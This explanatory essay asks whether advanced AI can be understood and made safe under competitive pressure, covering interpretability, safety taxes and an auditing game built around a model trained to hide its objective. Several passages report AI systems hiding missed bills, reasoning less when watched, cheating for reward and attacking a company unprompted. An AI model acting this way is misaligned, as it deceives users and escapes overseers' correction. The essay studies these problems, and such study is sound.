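# Will advanced AI be understood well enough to be made safe, and will competition prevent it?

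## What would it take to understand an AI and make it safe?

AI safety is research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, especially superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The companies closest to building one are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some in the field hope that by the time a superintelligent system exists, people will understand it well enough to make it safe. Skeptics reply that this understanding may come too late or fall short, or that companies in a hurry will not spend what it takes to use it.

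The people who design a machine usually know how it works, but AI models are an exception. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah. He contrasts them with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. When an AI model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it picks one word over another.

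A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Leading models have billions or trillions of weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text and other data and has it predict, for example, the next word. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the error would have been slightly smaller. This runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Reinforcement learning follows: the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer chooses the data and the scoring,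 but nobody writes the weights or specifies what the model should do in each case. The scoring also captures only part of what the developer wants. Bengio and colleagues note that predicting the next word well overlaps only partly with being accurate and helpful.

### Three levels of understanding

For safety purposes, understanding a model means being able to explain why it does what it does and predict what it will do in new situations. People can work toward this by testing the model, explaining its internal computation, or proving something about it, and each method gives a different degree of assurance. For example, if an AI assistant reads a household's email and pays its bills, the owner wants to know whether it will ever pay a forged invoice.

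The developer can start with tests. Suppose it sends the assistant 10,000 forged invoices and the assistant pays none of them. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests would be (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. So the developer can be fairly confident that the assistant pays fewer than 3 forgeries in 10,000. But if criminals send ten million forgeries in a month, the assistant could still pay up to about 3,000 of them. The estimate also holds only if the test forgeries resemble the ones criminals will send. Checking every input is infeasible for systems of this kind, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of a hundred words, and even though nearly all of them are gibberish, the rest are too many to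 test.

Two further problems grow as models become more capable. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently in real use. People also have to judge whether the model's work is correct. This is easy for invoices, but a human checking a superintelligent system's plans would be like a novice chess player checking a grandmaster's moves. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses this comparison, noting that a novice has great trouble spotting a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's.

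Explaining why a model behaves as it does can help predict its behaviour in situations that tests did not cover. Interpretability research looks for these explanations in the model's internal computations. An interpretability team would look for the patterns inside the assistant that respond to a forged invoice, and trace how they lead to a refusal. Suppose the team finds that the assistant refuses because it detects misspelt company names, which every forgery in its training happened to contain. Although the assistant has passed all 10,000 tests, the team can now predict that a forgery with correct spelling will get through. The explanation can still be incomplete, since finding one route to a refusal does not show that no other route leads to a payment. An explanation is easier to obtain from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but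 this text is itself an output of the model and may not match the underlying computation.

A proof would cover every email anyone could send, including those no tester thought of. It would need an exact definition of "forged invoice", and it would protect the household only as well as that definition matches real forgeries. An easier option is for the developer to put a short, ordinary program between the assistant and the bank that blocks any payee the owner has not approved. Programmers may well be able to prove that this program works, but their proof would not cover the assistant's behaviour. If the assistant talked the owner into approving a new payee, the program would let the payment through, just as it was designed to. For the models themselves, Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful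 behaviour.

### What counts as safe

How well we need to understand an AI to make it safe depends on what "safe" means. A perfectly safe system would have no chance of causing serious harm. Testing cannot establish this, because a system that passes every test could still fail at a rate too low for the tests to detect. An explanation of how the system works could establish it only if the explanation were complete. Perfect safety therefore requires something like a proof, and may be impossible. Engineers in other fields instead estimate the residual risk, the chance of harm that remains after all safety measures, and ask whether it is small enough to accept. One tool for this is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Askell and colleagues take a similar approach to AI, counting a system as responsibly developed if most people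 would tolerate its risks, given how severe the harms are, and would also accept the quality of the evidence behind the risk estimates. A developer who only guesses that the risk is low does not meet this standard, even if the guess is right.

How much risk people can tolerate depends heavily on the stakes. If an AI assistant has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of losing a household $500, the expected loss is five cents a year, and a refund repairs the damage. The same yearly chance of an accident that kills everyone on Earth means an expected 800,000 deaths a year and about a 1% chance of the accident over a century, and the damage could never be repaired. So an advocate of "acceptable" safety for a superintelligence may still be asking for an extremely small probability of failure and strong evidence that the system meets it. Who sets that probability is also unsettled. Bengio and colleagues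 find no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

A separate distinction concerns where the harm comes from. In misuse, a person directs the AI towards harm: a fraudster tells the bill-paying assistant to write convincing fake invoices, or a more ambitious criminal asks a stronger model for help with a biological weapon. In the other case the system acts on aims of its own that its developers never intended. The assistant might have learned in training to keep its record of paid bills clean, and start hiding the bills it missed. (Plain mistakes make up a third source, and for most users today the most familiar one.)

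Unintended aims and misuse need different remedies. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue what its developers and users intend, so it addresses unintended aims, but an aligned assistant could still help a fraudster commit fraud. To limit misuse, developers train models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them. Amodei argues that seeing inside a model would help with both problems. Developers could look for all the tricks that get a model past its refusals, which they now find one at a time by chance. They could also look for deceit directly. He writes that asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may carry some information, but nobody should rely on it. Misuse will still depend on things outside the model, such as who has access to it and what defences the victims have. Most of the argument about superintelligence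 concerns unintended aims.

### The hopeful argument in four claims

Some researchers have defended the hope that AI systems become easier to understand as they become more capable. To get from there to a safe superintelligence takes four claims:

1. Understanding is attainable. People, perhaps with help from AI, can learn to explain and predict even a superintelligent system well enough to find what is dangerous in it.
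2. Understanding arrives before the dangerous systems do.
3. Developers pay to apply it. This has to hold for every developer able to build such a system, careless ones included.
4. Applying it is enough. A developer who understands the system and acts on what it finds can bring the residual risk down to an acceptable level.

If any one of these claims is false, the conclusion no longer follows. If understanding is unattainable, there is nothing to apply. If it arrives five years late, it can explain an accident but not prevent it. If a developer skips it to save three months, that developer's model is as opaque as before. The claim that applying it is enough is the easiest to overlook, because finding a fault and removing it feel like the same job. Amodei compares interpretability to a medical scan, in which a doctor scans the patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Just as the patient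 needs a drug as well as a scan, an unsafe model needs a way to correct the faults that interpretability finds.

The argument needs all four claims to be true, so it deserves less confidence than any one of them. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance if the earlier ones are true should give the whole argument 0.8^4, or about 41%. AI could still turn out safe some other way, so the remaining 59% is not the probability of disaster. *Core views on AI safety* describes a range of possibilities. At the optimistic end, existing training methods are already enough for alignment, and developers could manage without understanding their models deeply. At the pessimistic end, nobody can control a system broadly smarter than its makers, and the only safe course is not to build one. The four-claim argument matters most between these extremes, where the danger is real but a large scientific effort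 can deal with it.

Competition between developers mainly affects whether understanding comes in time and whether developers give safety work the time and money it needs. It has little bearing on whether a superintelligence can be understood, or whether understanding would be enough to make it safe, because those depend mostly on what the systems are like. Rivals who hurry bring dangerous systems closer, and interpretability may not speed up by the same amount. Amodei calls this a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and he was much more confident that understanding is attainable than that it would come in time. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he also worried that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He argued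 that whoever is ahead by a year or two could use that time for safety work, whereas two countries that reach such AI together would find it essentially impossible to slow down.

### The safety tax and the two kinds of race

Whether developers make a system safe depends partly on how much they must give up to do it. This sacrifice, called the safety tax or alignment tax, can be extra money, extra time or lost performance. The entry *Alignment Tax* on the forum LessWrong describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so there is no reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its usefulness.

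Around the start of 2023, Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which describes three kinds of losses a developer may accept to make a model safer. The first is a performance tax, such as the bill-paying assistant refusing genuine invoices out of caution. Leike proposes measuring it by the extra computing power needed to make up for the loss. If the safer model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the unsafe one, the tax is 100%. The second is a development tax, which includes researchers' time, computing power and wages for the people who score answers. The third is a time-to-deployment tax, measured in weeks between a finished pre-training run and a model fit for sale. Some of these taxes can be negative, because customers often prefer an aligned model to one fresh from pre-training, which is not trying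 to help them. But Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. A monopolist would feel some of the same pressure, since delay postpones its revenue from the model.

The cost of safety also depends on how a developer spreads it across the system's actions. Ozzie Gooen, in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026), objects to the assumption that every action must carry the same cost. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, and the developer spends a hundred times as much on that one, total costs rise by only about 10%. The household could have the assistant pay the electricity company as usual and reserve the expensive checks for large sums to new payees. But somebody must know beforehand which actions are dangerous, which again takes some understanding of the system and its surroundings.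 It also matters whether the cost recurs. Owen Cotton-Barratt observes in *Safety tax functions* (2024) that people sometimes talk of safety as a problem to solve once, after which the spending can stop, and sometimes as a share of resources to spend forever. A competitive industry could more easily absorb a one-time cost, especially if developers share the solution.

Rivalry can raise or lower spending on safety. In a race to the bottom, rivals each lower their safety standards so as not to fall behind. Askell and colleagues describe one company cutting its testing to finish sooner, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut theirs to catch up. The companies end up roughly where they started relative to one another, but all their products are riskier than if everyone had kept to the original standard. This can happen even if every company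 cares about safety. Each would prefer that all keep the standard, but each still gains by dropping it if being first is worth enough.

In a race to the top, rivals each raise their safety standards because customers, staff or regulators reward it. If banks refused to connect to any bill-paying assistant without a published safety record, its makers would start to compete on their records. Anthropic lists starting such a race among its company values in *Making AI systems you can rely on*. The reward works only if somebody can tell which systems are safer, which is hard when the models are opaque. Askell and colleagues expect that customers who cannot judge how risky a system is will not pay more for a safer one. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on LessWrong, argues that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. That is tolerable with bill-paying assistants,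 because one company's faulty product does not harm the customers of careful companies. With a superintelligence, one developer who stays out of the race to the top could be enough to harm the customers of all the others.

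## Why might understanding improve as AI becomes more capable?

Researchers have given several reasons to hope that people will understand AI better as it becomes more capable, even though a more capable model usually has more weights and does more things that need explaining. Models may come to use concepts that people share, and they may become better subjects for safety experiments. People may also fix problems while they are still small, or refuse to buy products that fail.

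### Shared concepts

In 2019, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, expected AI systems to become more interpretable as they become more powerful. He was one of several researchers relatively optimistic about AI safety whom the research group AI Impacts interviewed that year. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (AI Impacts, 2019), he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction, even without further effort from people who worry about humanity's long-term future. The figure covers only AI that works against humans, so it excludes, for example, misuse and a slow loss of control in which AI systems end up running the economy without deceiving anyone. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Asya Bergal (2019) called the 90% unusually large and also found his expectation about interpretability unusual.

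Shah's reasoning concerns features, the properties of an input that a model detects and uses. A model that handles only a narrow range of inputs can rely on features that are useless elsewhere, as the bill-paying assistant does when it spots forged invoices by their misspelt company names. A model that handles every kind of document needs features that work more widely, such as whether the writer is trying to deceive the reader. People use those features too, because they deal with the same world. Shah expected capable systems to have concepts of objects, causes, three-dimensional space, wanting and manipulation, though not in exactly the form humans have them.

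If he is right, researchers who look inside a strong model should find things they recognise. Shah pointed to a technique that Chris Olah used on image classifiers (models that label pictures). The researcher picks one unit in the network and adjusts a picture step by step until the unit responds as strongly as possible. The resulting picture suggests what the unit detects. In 2019 the results were often strange, and Shah joked about a detector for "lemon tennis balls". He imagined that a similar search in a future model might find a unit that responds when one person in a conversation is trying to deceive the other.

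Olah had reached a similar view from his own work. Amodei recounts that Olah was one of the first people to try to understand the inside of neural networks systematically, when most experts thought it impossible. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a curve that Olah drew of how interpretability changes as models get stronger. It starts high because very simple models are easy to understand, such as a formula for house prices that adds $3,000 per square metre and subtracts $20,000 for a busy road. Interpretability then falls, which Olah attributed to models being too small to hold the concepts they need and using confused ones instead. As models grow further, their concepts become crisper and interpretability rises again. Olah's evidence was that he found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012. He expected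 interpretability to fall again around human level, as models begin to use concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

Two image classifiers are weak evidence for a curve that extends to superintelligence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues later tested a related idea on many more models by comparing how different networks represent the same data. In one test, they took a set of captioned pictures and found which pictures a vision model represents most similarly to a given picture, and which captions a language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption. They then measured how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The overlap grew as the language models got better, even though those models had learned only from text. Huh and colleagues suggest that strong models converge because they are all modelling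 the same world.

Their result gives some support to Shah's claim that the world pushes models towards certain concepts. But the overlap between vision and language models reached only about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot. Two models can also share concepts that people don't have. Some of the similarity between models may come from developers training most large models on similar data with similar methods.

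Concepts beyond the human range are a more serious difficulty, as both Shah and Olah accept. A superintelligence would be on the last part of Olah's curve, where interpretability falls. So even if the curve is right, people would understand AI best at around human level, and less as it became more dangerous. The decline could be gentle if people can learn the new concepts with effort, as a student learns calculus. It could also start early, because minds need not acquire concepts in the same order, and a model might find useful concepts that people lack long before it matches them overall.

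In reply, Shah proposed aiming first for systems about ten times as intelligent as humans, which he thought would still use familiar concepts, and then asking those systems to help with stronger ones. Hubinger suggests that the final drop in Olah's curve might disappear if people had AI help interpreting the model. Both ideas depend on AI systems doing safety work that people can trust.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, suspects in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that the algorithms inside AI systems, even today's, are inherently messy. If so, researchers must choose between an explanation that people can follow and one that describes the system correctly in 99.999% of cases. For safety, he would choose the second. He values interpretability as a diagnostic tool, for example to check which of two training methods produces more deception. But he doesn't think alignment depends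 on it, because people already get corporations and large software systems to meet specifications without fully understanding them.

Shah called this part of his case an intuition, and it counted for less in his 90% estimate than his expectation that people would correct problems as they arose. He also agreed with an interviewer that people could interpret a system and still fail to make it safe.

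### Better test subjects

Early AI models were too limited to do much harm or to teach researchers much about preventing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says this is why he saw little sense in slowing AI down in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he also wants the time used for interpretability, testing and better-run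 operations.

More capable AI can give researchers behaviour they can observe directly, as the bill-paying assistant shows. If a chatbot can't pay bills, a researcher can only ask it what it would do about a missed one. A researcher can put a stronger assistant in charge of a simulated household and watch it hide a missed bill. The researcher can then look for the internal computation responsible, change the training and see whether the behaviour stops.

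Safety researchers also get better tools as the field advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave, a Berkeley doctoral student, objected to arguments that treat a safety problem as hopeless because nobody can solve it yet. He argued that people will need the solution only once they have the more advanced techniques required to build a dangerous AI, and that some of those techniques may make the problem easier. For instance, he thought models trained on large amounts of raw data might learn human concepts without anyone having to write them down. He attributed about a tenth of his optimism to this argument.

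Barak expects the lessons of today's experiments to apply to future AI systems to some extent, because he assumes those systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones. He therefore doubts that a safety method will work on later models if it shows no sign of working on current ones. But a method that works on every current model could still fail on a stronger one.

OpenAI gave a reason to expect such a failure when it set up a team in 2023 to work on aligning superintelligence. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, warned that current alignment techniques would stop working once models became too smart for people to supervise. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in Transformer, quotes this warning but also reports that Leike, now at Anthropic, sees frontier models becoming more aligned with every iteration. These views are compatible, because training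 can keep improving models as long as people can tell good work from bad, and stop helping when they can't.

Several people close to the work are more optimistic about current and near-term models than about later ones. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better scoring and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Amodei's comparison with bacteria also gives a reason for doubt, because if the models of 2023 were too simple to teach us about those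 of 2026, the models of 2026 may be too simple to teach us about a superintelligence.

Stronger models can also be harder to observe. Luisa Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes safety tests of Astra, an OpenAI model that detected about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. Such a model gives researchers more behaviour to study than a 2023 chatbot did, but that behaviour is harder to interpret.

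Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risks can never be precisely zero but that the right choices can make them very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair when applied to superintelligence. Abundant evidence about current models makes safety research more productive, but we can't tell from it how much of that research will still apply to models nobody has built.

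### Fixing problems while they are small

Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually. Systems would then have failures far less serious than extinction before any could fail catastrophically, and people would learn from them. He thought that an AI trying to cause extinction would almost certainly have to deceive people, since otherwise they would notice and switch it off. He would be very surprised if that were the first deception anyone had seen. Long before then, an assistant might hide a missed electricity bill. The household would get a reminder from the company, and the developer would want to know why the assistant hadn't mentioned the bill.

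This works only if developers fix the cause of a problem. If they only punish the symptom, the assistant may learn to hide bills more carefully, perhaps by intercepting the reminder. Shah knew that other researchers expected such superficial fixes, and he wasn't sure why their intuitions differed from his. He gave the example of fairness, which attracted a great deal of research after people noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Companies kept deploying the systems, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. But that reasoning applies only to harm that society can tolerate while the research goes on.

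By late 2026 there was evidence on both sides. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei writes that the economic damage was minimal, but that a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. This is the kind of early warning Shah had expected, but it was not especially prompt. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and that the public did not learn how serious things were until August.

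There is also evidence that superficial fixes are a danger. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano was also among the optimists AI Impacts interviewed in 2019. He now puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he hopes they will do better.

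Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that superintelligence would be fatal, think that even taking every warning seriously and fixing every cause developers find would not be enough. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they distinguish the period before an AI is able to kill everyone from the period after. Engineers can experiment and make mistakes only in the first period. Their methods then have to work in the second, under conditions they could not test, and a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on the ground, but some faults appear only in space, where nobody can reach it to make repairs.

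Warnings alone do not settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that weaker systems will misbehave first and still deny that fixing those systems shows what a superintelligence will do. Shah's case depends on each generation being similar enough to the next for the fixes to carry over. In the same interview, he put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI instead advanced in a sudden jump, though he was much less certain of that number than of his others.

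Others question whether a superintelligence's first failure would really be irreversible. Gleave points out that to destroy humanity, an AI would have to outsmart everyone working together against it. It would also start without property or legal protection, while its opponents would know a lot about how it works. Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, just as it has so far survived Kim Jong Un, whom he considers one of the most misaligned people who ever lived and who has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs.

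The comparison works if other powers, including other AI systems, stay strong enough to contain the one that fails. It works less well if one system becomes far more powerful than the rest, or if the others share its faults because their developers trained them in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection matters even if it is uncertain that a failure would be irreversible. If there is a 10% chance that people could not recover from the first serious failure, then a plan that relies on learning from failures has at least a 10% chance of not working, because no one could apply the lesson.

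### Customers who want reliable products

Developers might also improve safety because customers demand it. Few households would keep an assistant that paid forged invoices, and a bank would have to be even more careful. As people use AI for more important work, an unreliable system can do them more harm, so they should be willing to pay more for a reliable one. Gleave expected many commercially valuable uses of AI to require solving some safety problems. His example was telling a system what people want. Programmers had found that they could express only some goals as a score, so researchers were putting more work into systems that learn by imitating people.

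Barak partly agrees with this argument. He regards safety as one of an AI's capabilities, so it should improve like the others when developers put more resources into it. He also expects safety to matter more to customers as AI systems act more on their own. But he doesn't think it will be solved automatically, because markets and institutions adapt slowly and the technical work takes time.

Aviation, his main example, is both encouraging and discouraging. Only about one in 16 million modern commercial flights has a fatal accident, which is far better than anyone can promise for an AI agent. However, deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, halving roughly every seven and a half years. Airlines could also measure their progress by whether each plane landed safely, whereas a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

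Computer security moves faster than aviation but has had similar delays. MD5 produces a short fingerprint of a file so that people can check whether anyone has altered it. Barak notes that experts knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996 and that practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it instead of a better method as late as 2020.

Staff can put pressure on developers sooner than customers do. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But recruits, like customers, can only reward what they can see, so their pressure is better at removing everyday faults than at preventing rare disasters.

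Barak has since expressed more worry about the direction of AI. Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor other AI, but thinks they will quickly lose it on the current path.

### How much time is there?

All these hopes depend on how fast AI advances while people study it, correct it or wait for the market to react. One common measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts.

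Anthropic estimates in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this horizon doubles about every four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), based on the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At a four-month doubling time, if a safety method takes 18 months to develop and put into use, the horizon doubles 18 / 4 = 4.5 times in that period. Models can then do tasks 2^4.5, or about 23, times as long as when the work began.

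This result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019. The table applies all three rates to a model that starts with a 12-hour horizon, counting 40 hours as a working week.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length | A 12-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
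| 196 days | 2.8 | about 7 times | 2 working weeks |
| 4 months | 4.5 | about 23 times | 7 working weeks |
| 89 days | 6.2 | about 71 times | 21 working weeks |

METR cannot yet measure most of that range. In May 2026 it said that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimates below that can also change substantially. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, *AI #157* reported a horizon of 14.5 hours. METR corrected its modelling in March, which cut recent values by up to 20%, and later sources give about 12 hours. The trend could also change, particularly if AI speeds up AI research. Christiano told Patel that, without a slowdown, he sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year. If that happened, an 18-month project would finish too late.

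A time horizon also doesn't measure danger or how hard a model is to understand. A model that can do tasks 23 times longer isn't necessarily 23 times harder to make safe. Making it safe depends on how far a safety method keeps working beyond the models its developers tested it on. Suppose the method works until task lengths have grown eightfold, which is three doublings. At four months per doubling, developers have 12 months to get it into use, so an 18-month project would finish six months late. If they slowed progress so that each doubling took eight months, they would have 24 months, and the same project would finish six months early.

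## How well are the most capable systems understood now?

Researchers can find some of the concepts inside a leading AI model, follow a few of its reasoning steps, and change its answers by altering those concepts or steps. But they cannot explain most of what the model does or show that the unexplained part contains nothing dangerous. Bengio and colleagues caution that the methods for explaining a model's outputs rest on major simplifying assumptions and can lead to false conclusions if used incorrectly.

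### How researchers look inside a model

When a model reads an email, each unit in each layer has an activation, a number that measures how strongly the unit is responding. Researchers treat a layer's activations as a position in a space with one dimension for each unit. A concept usually corresponds to a direction in that space. When the bill-paying assistant reads about an invoice, its activations shift in the "invoice" direction, and a larger shift means the concept is more active.

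Most units in a language model respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, which makes the model harder to understand than if each unit stood for one concept. This happens because the model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units, which is called superposition. Amodei recounts that researchers did find some units that stood for one concept in early image models, such as a car detector that responds when wheel detectors below it respond.

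Suppose a model has two units and three concepts: invoices, music and bridges. It could represent an invoice as (1, 0), music as (−0.5, 0.87) and a bridge as (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows spaced at equal angles. Activations of (2, 0) match the invoice arrow best, so a researcher who knows the arrows can tell that the text is about an invoice. Neither unit detects music on its own, because the first responds identically to music and bridges, and the second responds to both. If all three concepts are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activations are (0, 0), as if nothing were active. The scheme works because most texts involve only a few of a model's concepts at once.

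Researchers don't know a real model's feature directions in advance, so they look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild the model's activations by adding up a few directions from a very long list. Each direction may be a feature. To label it, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, often with help from another AI. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

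The next step is to trace how features affect one another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Amodei calls a connected group of features like this a circuit.

A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the answer changes. If they replace the "Texas" feature with the "California" feature and the model answers "Sacramento", the model was probably using the state to find the capital. If it still answers "Austin", their explanation is wrong or incomplete. Anthropic publicly demonstrated this kind of change by strengthening the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

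### What circuit tracing explained

In 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps between a particular prompt and a model's response. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, by the programmer Simon Willison, describes how the company applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. This fits Rohin Shah's expectation that capable models rely on general concepts, since a model that handled each language separately would have to learn everything three times. Researchers also found that a model plans its rhymes ahead when writing a poem.

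Anthropic's researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from these successes. The estimate is rough, and the researchers judged what was satisfying. It covers only the prompts they chose, so it does not mean they understood a quarter of the model.

For safety, it matters a great deal which prompts remain unexplained. If researchers could explain a quarter of the assistant's decisions to pay or refuse an invoice, all the mistakes might still be in the other three quarters. Mistakes might be more common there because a decision that rests on one clear reason is easier to trace than one that depends on hundreds of weak hints.

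Finding circuits also takes a lot of labour. Amodei wrote in 2025 that researchers, working by hand, had found only a small number of circuits, and that a model probably contains millions. At an hour per circuit, one researcher working full-time would need 500 years to find a million. Anthropic was therefore trying to automate the search.

### Searching for a planted objective

Even a partial understanding of a model would be valuable if it let people find the model's dangerous aims. To test whether it does, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to investigate the model.

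The objective concerned reward models, which are AI models that score another model's answers during training. A reward model is supposed to give high scores to the answers people would like, but it makes mistakes. For example, it might score any email higher if it opens with a compliment. A model that learns to get high scores would then open every email with a compliment, even one telling a household that its electricity is about to be cut off.

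The red team, which built the test, first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to do other things it had read would score highly, though it had never been rewarded for them. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits. The red team also trained it to conceal this aim.

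Four other teams, the blue teams, then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, questioning the model and examining its features with sparse autoencoders. Three of the four found the objective, and only those three had access to the training data.

This is encouraging, but four teams are a small sample, and it is hard to say how much interpretability contributed. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams made good use of it, but they could also search the data that had taught the model its objective, which outside assessors often cannot do. A real company also puts far more work into making its model sound friendly than the red team did, so a real hidden aim might be harder to draw out by asking questions.

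When auditors of a real model report no problem, the model may be fine or they may have missed something. Planted objectives help because the red team knows what it planted and can count what the auditors miss. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of such a model so other researchers could test their tools on it. But a tool that finds every planted objective could still miss one that arose by accident, because accidental objectives may have a different form inside the model.

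### Reading the words a model does not write

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a method for making some of a model's silent reasoning readable, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to use that word, immediately or later.

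To find these directions, the researchers calculate what would happen if they changed the activations at one layer very slightly. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final activations, from which the model chooses its next word. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional to its size, and a table of numbers called a Jacobian gives the proportions. The researchers average this table over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

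J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

They then multiply the layer's activations by J and apply the model's last step, which turns final activations into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are those the model is most disposed to use.

Averaging over many prompts separates a concept from the effects it happens to have in one text. In an email about a bill due on Tuesday, slightly more activity in the "invoice" direction might make the model more likely to write "Tuesday". Averaged over 1,000 prompts, the effect on "Tuesday" mostly disappears, while the effect on "invoice" remains.

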